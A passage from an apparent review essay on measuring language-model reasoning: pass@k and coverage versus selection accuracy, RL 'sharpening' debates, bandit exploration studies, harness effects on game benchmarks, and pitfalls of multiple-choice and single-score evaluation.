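The two sides may partly be describing the same process at different levels. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of a correct chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the chain about once in a million attempts, and its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training raises its accuracy on single steps to 90%, it completes 12% of chains and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

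A constructive planner improves in the same way when its parts become more reliable. Whether to call the result a new ability depends on whether one counts steps or finished solutions. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence that these gains extend to longer problems. After training on problems made by joining two others, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.4% on problems made from three, compared with 40.3% for a model trained only on the originals. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters also improved, by 10 to 27 points. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the number of solvable problems grew.

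Researchers have so far learned only a little about this from looking inside models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model favoured but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the sharpening view for one narrow kind of reasoning.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the effect of training depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. That fits most of these results. Ordinary training on mathematics that a model can already partly do mainly helps it choose better among the answers it could already produce, and often reduces coverage at large k. Training can increase coverage when it concentrates on unsolved problems, starts early or covers unfamiliar tasks. The strongest version of Yue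 and colleagues' claim, that reinforcement learning cannot increase coverage at all, therefore no longer looks right.

### Exploring and exploiting separately

A model that returns a single sampled answer hasn't compared anything, so pass@k tests only its generator. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tests proposing and choosing separately, using bandit problems. In these problems, a player repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new actions against using the best one found so far.

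In the "exploitation" half, the researchers gave the model a set of actions and a record of past rewards, and asked it to pick the best action. With five actions and no other information, GPT-5-mini was always right, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly. The task became harder when the best action depended on a set of numbers shown before each choice. Newer and larger models generally did better, but simple linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to past rewards, beat the models. It also did better than the models in a text-based version where rewards did not follow straight lines, although it was right only about 70% of the time.

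Letting a model run Python code helped it with the number-based problem, but on the text-based version, GPT-4o with a code interpreter did worst of all the configurations tested.

In the "exploration" half, a model proposed a short list of actions, and a standard bandit algorithm then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. The researchers used three tasks:

- Films: the model picked 10 or 19 films from a database of 1,682, and each user's ratings determined the rewards.
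- Paper titles: GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and suggested titles, which earned more the closer they were in meaning to the real one.
- Open questions: models suggested answers, which earned more the closer they were to a contrarian answer that another model had written.

With ten films, lists from the language models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5 scored 735 and 672 points, compared with 570 for random lists. On the open questions, the models' average reward was 0.5 to 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for random points in the numerical space used to measure similarity of meaning.

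Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for suggesting candidates but not yet very good at exploiting data, and that reasoning models are the most promising. The contrast is partly due to their choice of baselines. They compared the models with linear regression, which is good at choosing from numerical data, but tested suggestions for answering a philosophical question against random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which is a weak baseline.

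Two of the three exploration tasks also come closer to constructive deliberation, because the models had to write the options (titles and answers) themselves. The film task involved selective deliberation, since the models chose from a long, complete list in the prompt.

The scores for exploration don't measure coverage directly either, because the bandit algorithm uses some of its 1,000 rounds to try worse options. Mistral's score fell from 735 to 675 when its list grew from 10 films to 19. A longer list can contain a better film and still score lower, because the algorithm has more films to try. A researcher interested only in coverage would record the best option on each list.

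### Scores of a model and its surroundings

The program around a language model, often called a harness, can affect the model's score as much as the model does. The harness presents the task, passes on the model's actions, and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In Harris and Slivkins's number-based problem, GPT-4 overtook the newer GPT-5.2 once GPT-4 could run Python code.

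Memory could matter as much as tools. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a harness that shows it only its last few moves, and 95% with one that keeps a full record. If other models were tested with the first harness, 60% is the fair figure for comparing them, but it reflects how that harness presents past moves as well as the model's own ability. The 35-point difference would show that the model could do much better with a full record, but not whether the record helped it think of better moves, choose better among them or avoid repeating its mistakes.

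A weak result can be ambiguous in the same way. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and 106 people on 100 newly built versions of popular computer games. New games make it harder to succeed with a memorised solution. Each person had two minutes per game. For the models, the harness paused the game every second and provided recent screenshots and notes, and the model then gave its actions for the next second.

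The best model's geometric mean score over the games was 8.5% of the typical human score. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, and Ying and colleagues counted those scores as 1% of the human level. If 35% of the games were at that floor, the geometric mean over the rest would be about 27%.

All the models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how the game worked. Many games require several of these abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one a model lacks. Ying and colleagues also consider whether their harness kept the models from reacting quickly enough. The models were from the GPT-5.2 generation, and newer ones may do considerably better.

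### What a multiple-choice test can miss

A multiple-choice test supplies the options, so it measures selection accuracy but not coverage. Suppose a model picks the right plan from four in 90% of cases but can write an adequate plan in only 5%. It would look like a competent planner on the test, but without the list it would succeed at most 5% of the time.

The test can also miss a planner's ability to build options. If a tester shows the delivery robot its two stored plans and asks which one averages under 30 minutes, the correct answer is "neither", and the tester might conclude that the robot can't meet that target. But a constructive robot could meet it by building the 27.5-minute plan, which the tester didn't list. This is the more serious mistake for someone who wants to know whether a system could find a way round a restriction.

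Free-form answers don't solve the problem if the marker relies on a list. A marker who compares each plan with three approved solutions will reject a valid fourth. PDDL problems avoid this, because their checkers accept any valid plan. Many practical tasks have no such checker, so a person has to judge unexpected answers.

An assessment of what a system could do should include free generation with the best checker available, and state how many attempts the system had. If users can run the system a thousand times and test the results, a low score on one attempt is poor evidence that it lacks an ability. An assessment of how reliably the system works in ordinary use should instead emphasize results from few attempts with weaker checking, since most users won't have a perfect checker or the patience for a thousand attempts.

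### Whether end results are enough

Someone who only wants parcels delivered may not care how a planner finds its routes. On this view, Systems A and B are equally good because both succeed 45% of the time. Separating coverage from selection accuracy also takes extra work and is somewhat artificial for a model that proposes, judges and revises within one text.

If only end results matter, as this view holds, a system that does better in one set-up should usually still do better when the evaluator changes. Chen and colleagues' results on MATH-500 contradict this. With one attempt, the base model scored 64.5% and a model trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, scored 77.5%. With 256 attempts and an automatic checker, the base model scored 96.2% and the GRPO model 93.0%. Someone who had a checker and could run 256 attempts would have picked the wrong model by relying on the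 single-attempt scores.

Testers who prefer end results can measure them in both set-ups, but then they no longer rely on a single score. Comparing results across different evaluators and lists of options is also how testers estimate coverage and selection accuracy. Those estimates can save work by predicting how a new combination will perform, as with A and B, provided the selection accuracy carries over. If a system's ability to choose changes with the source of its options, testers still have to try the new combination. A company that runs one fixed system on problems that don't change can rely on the end result alone.
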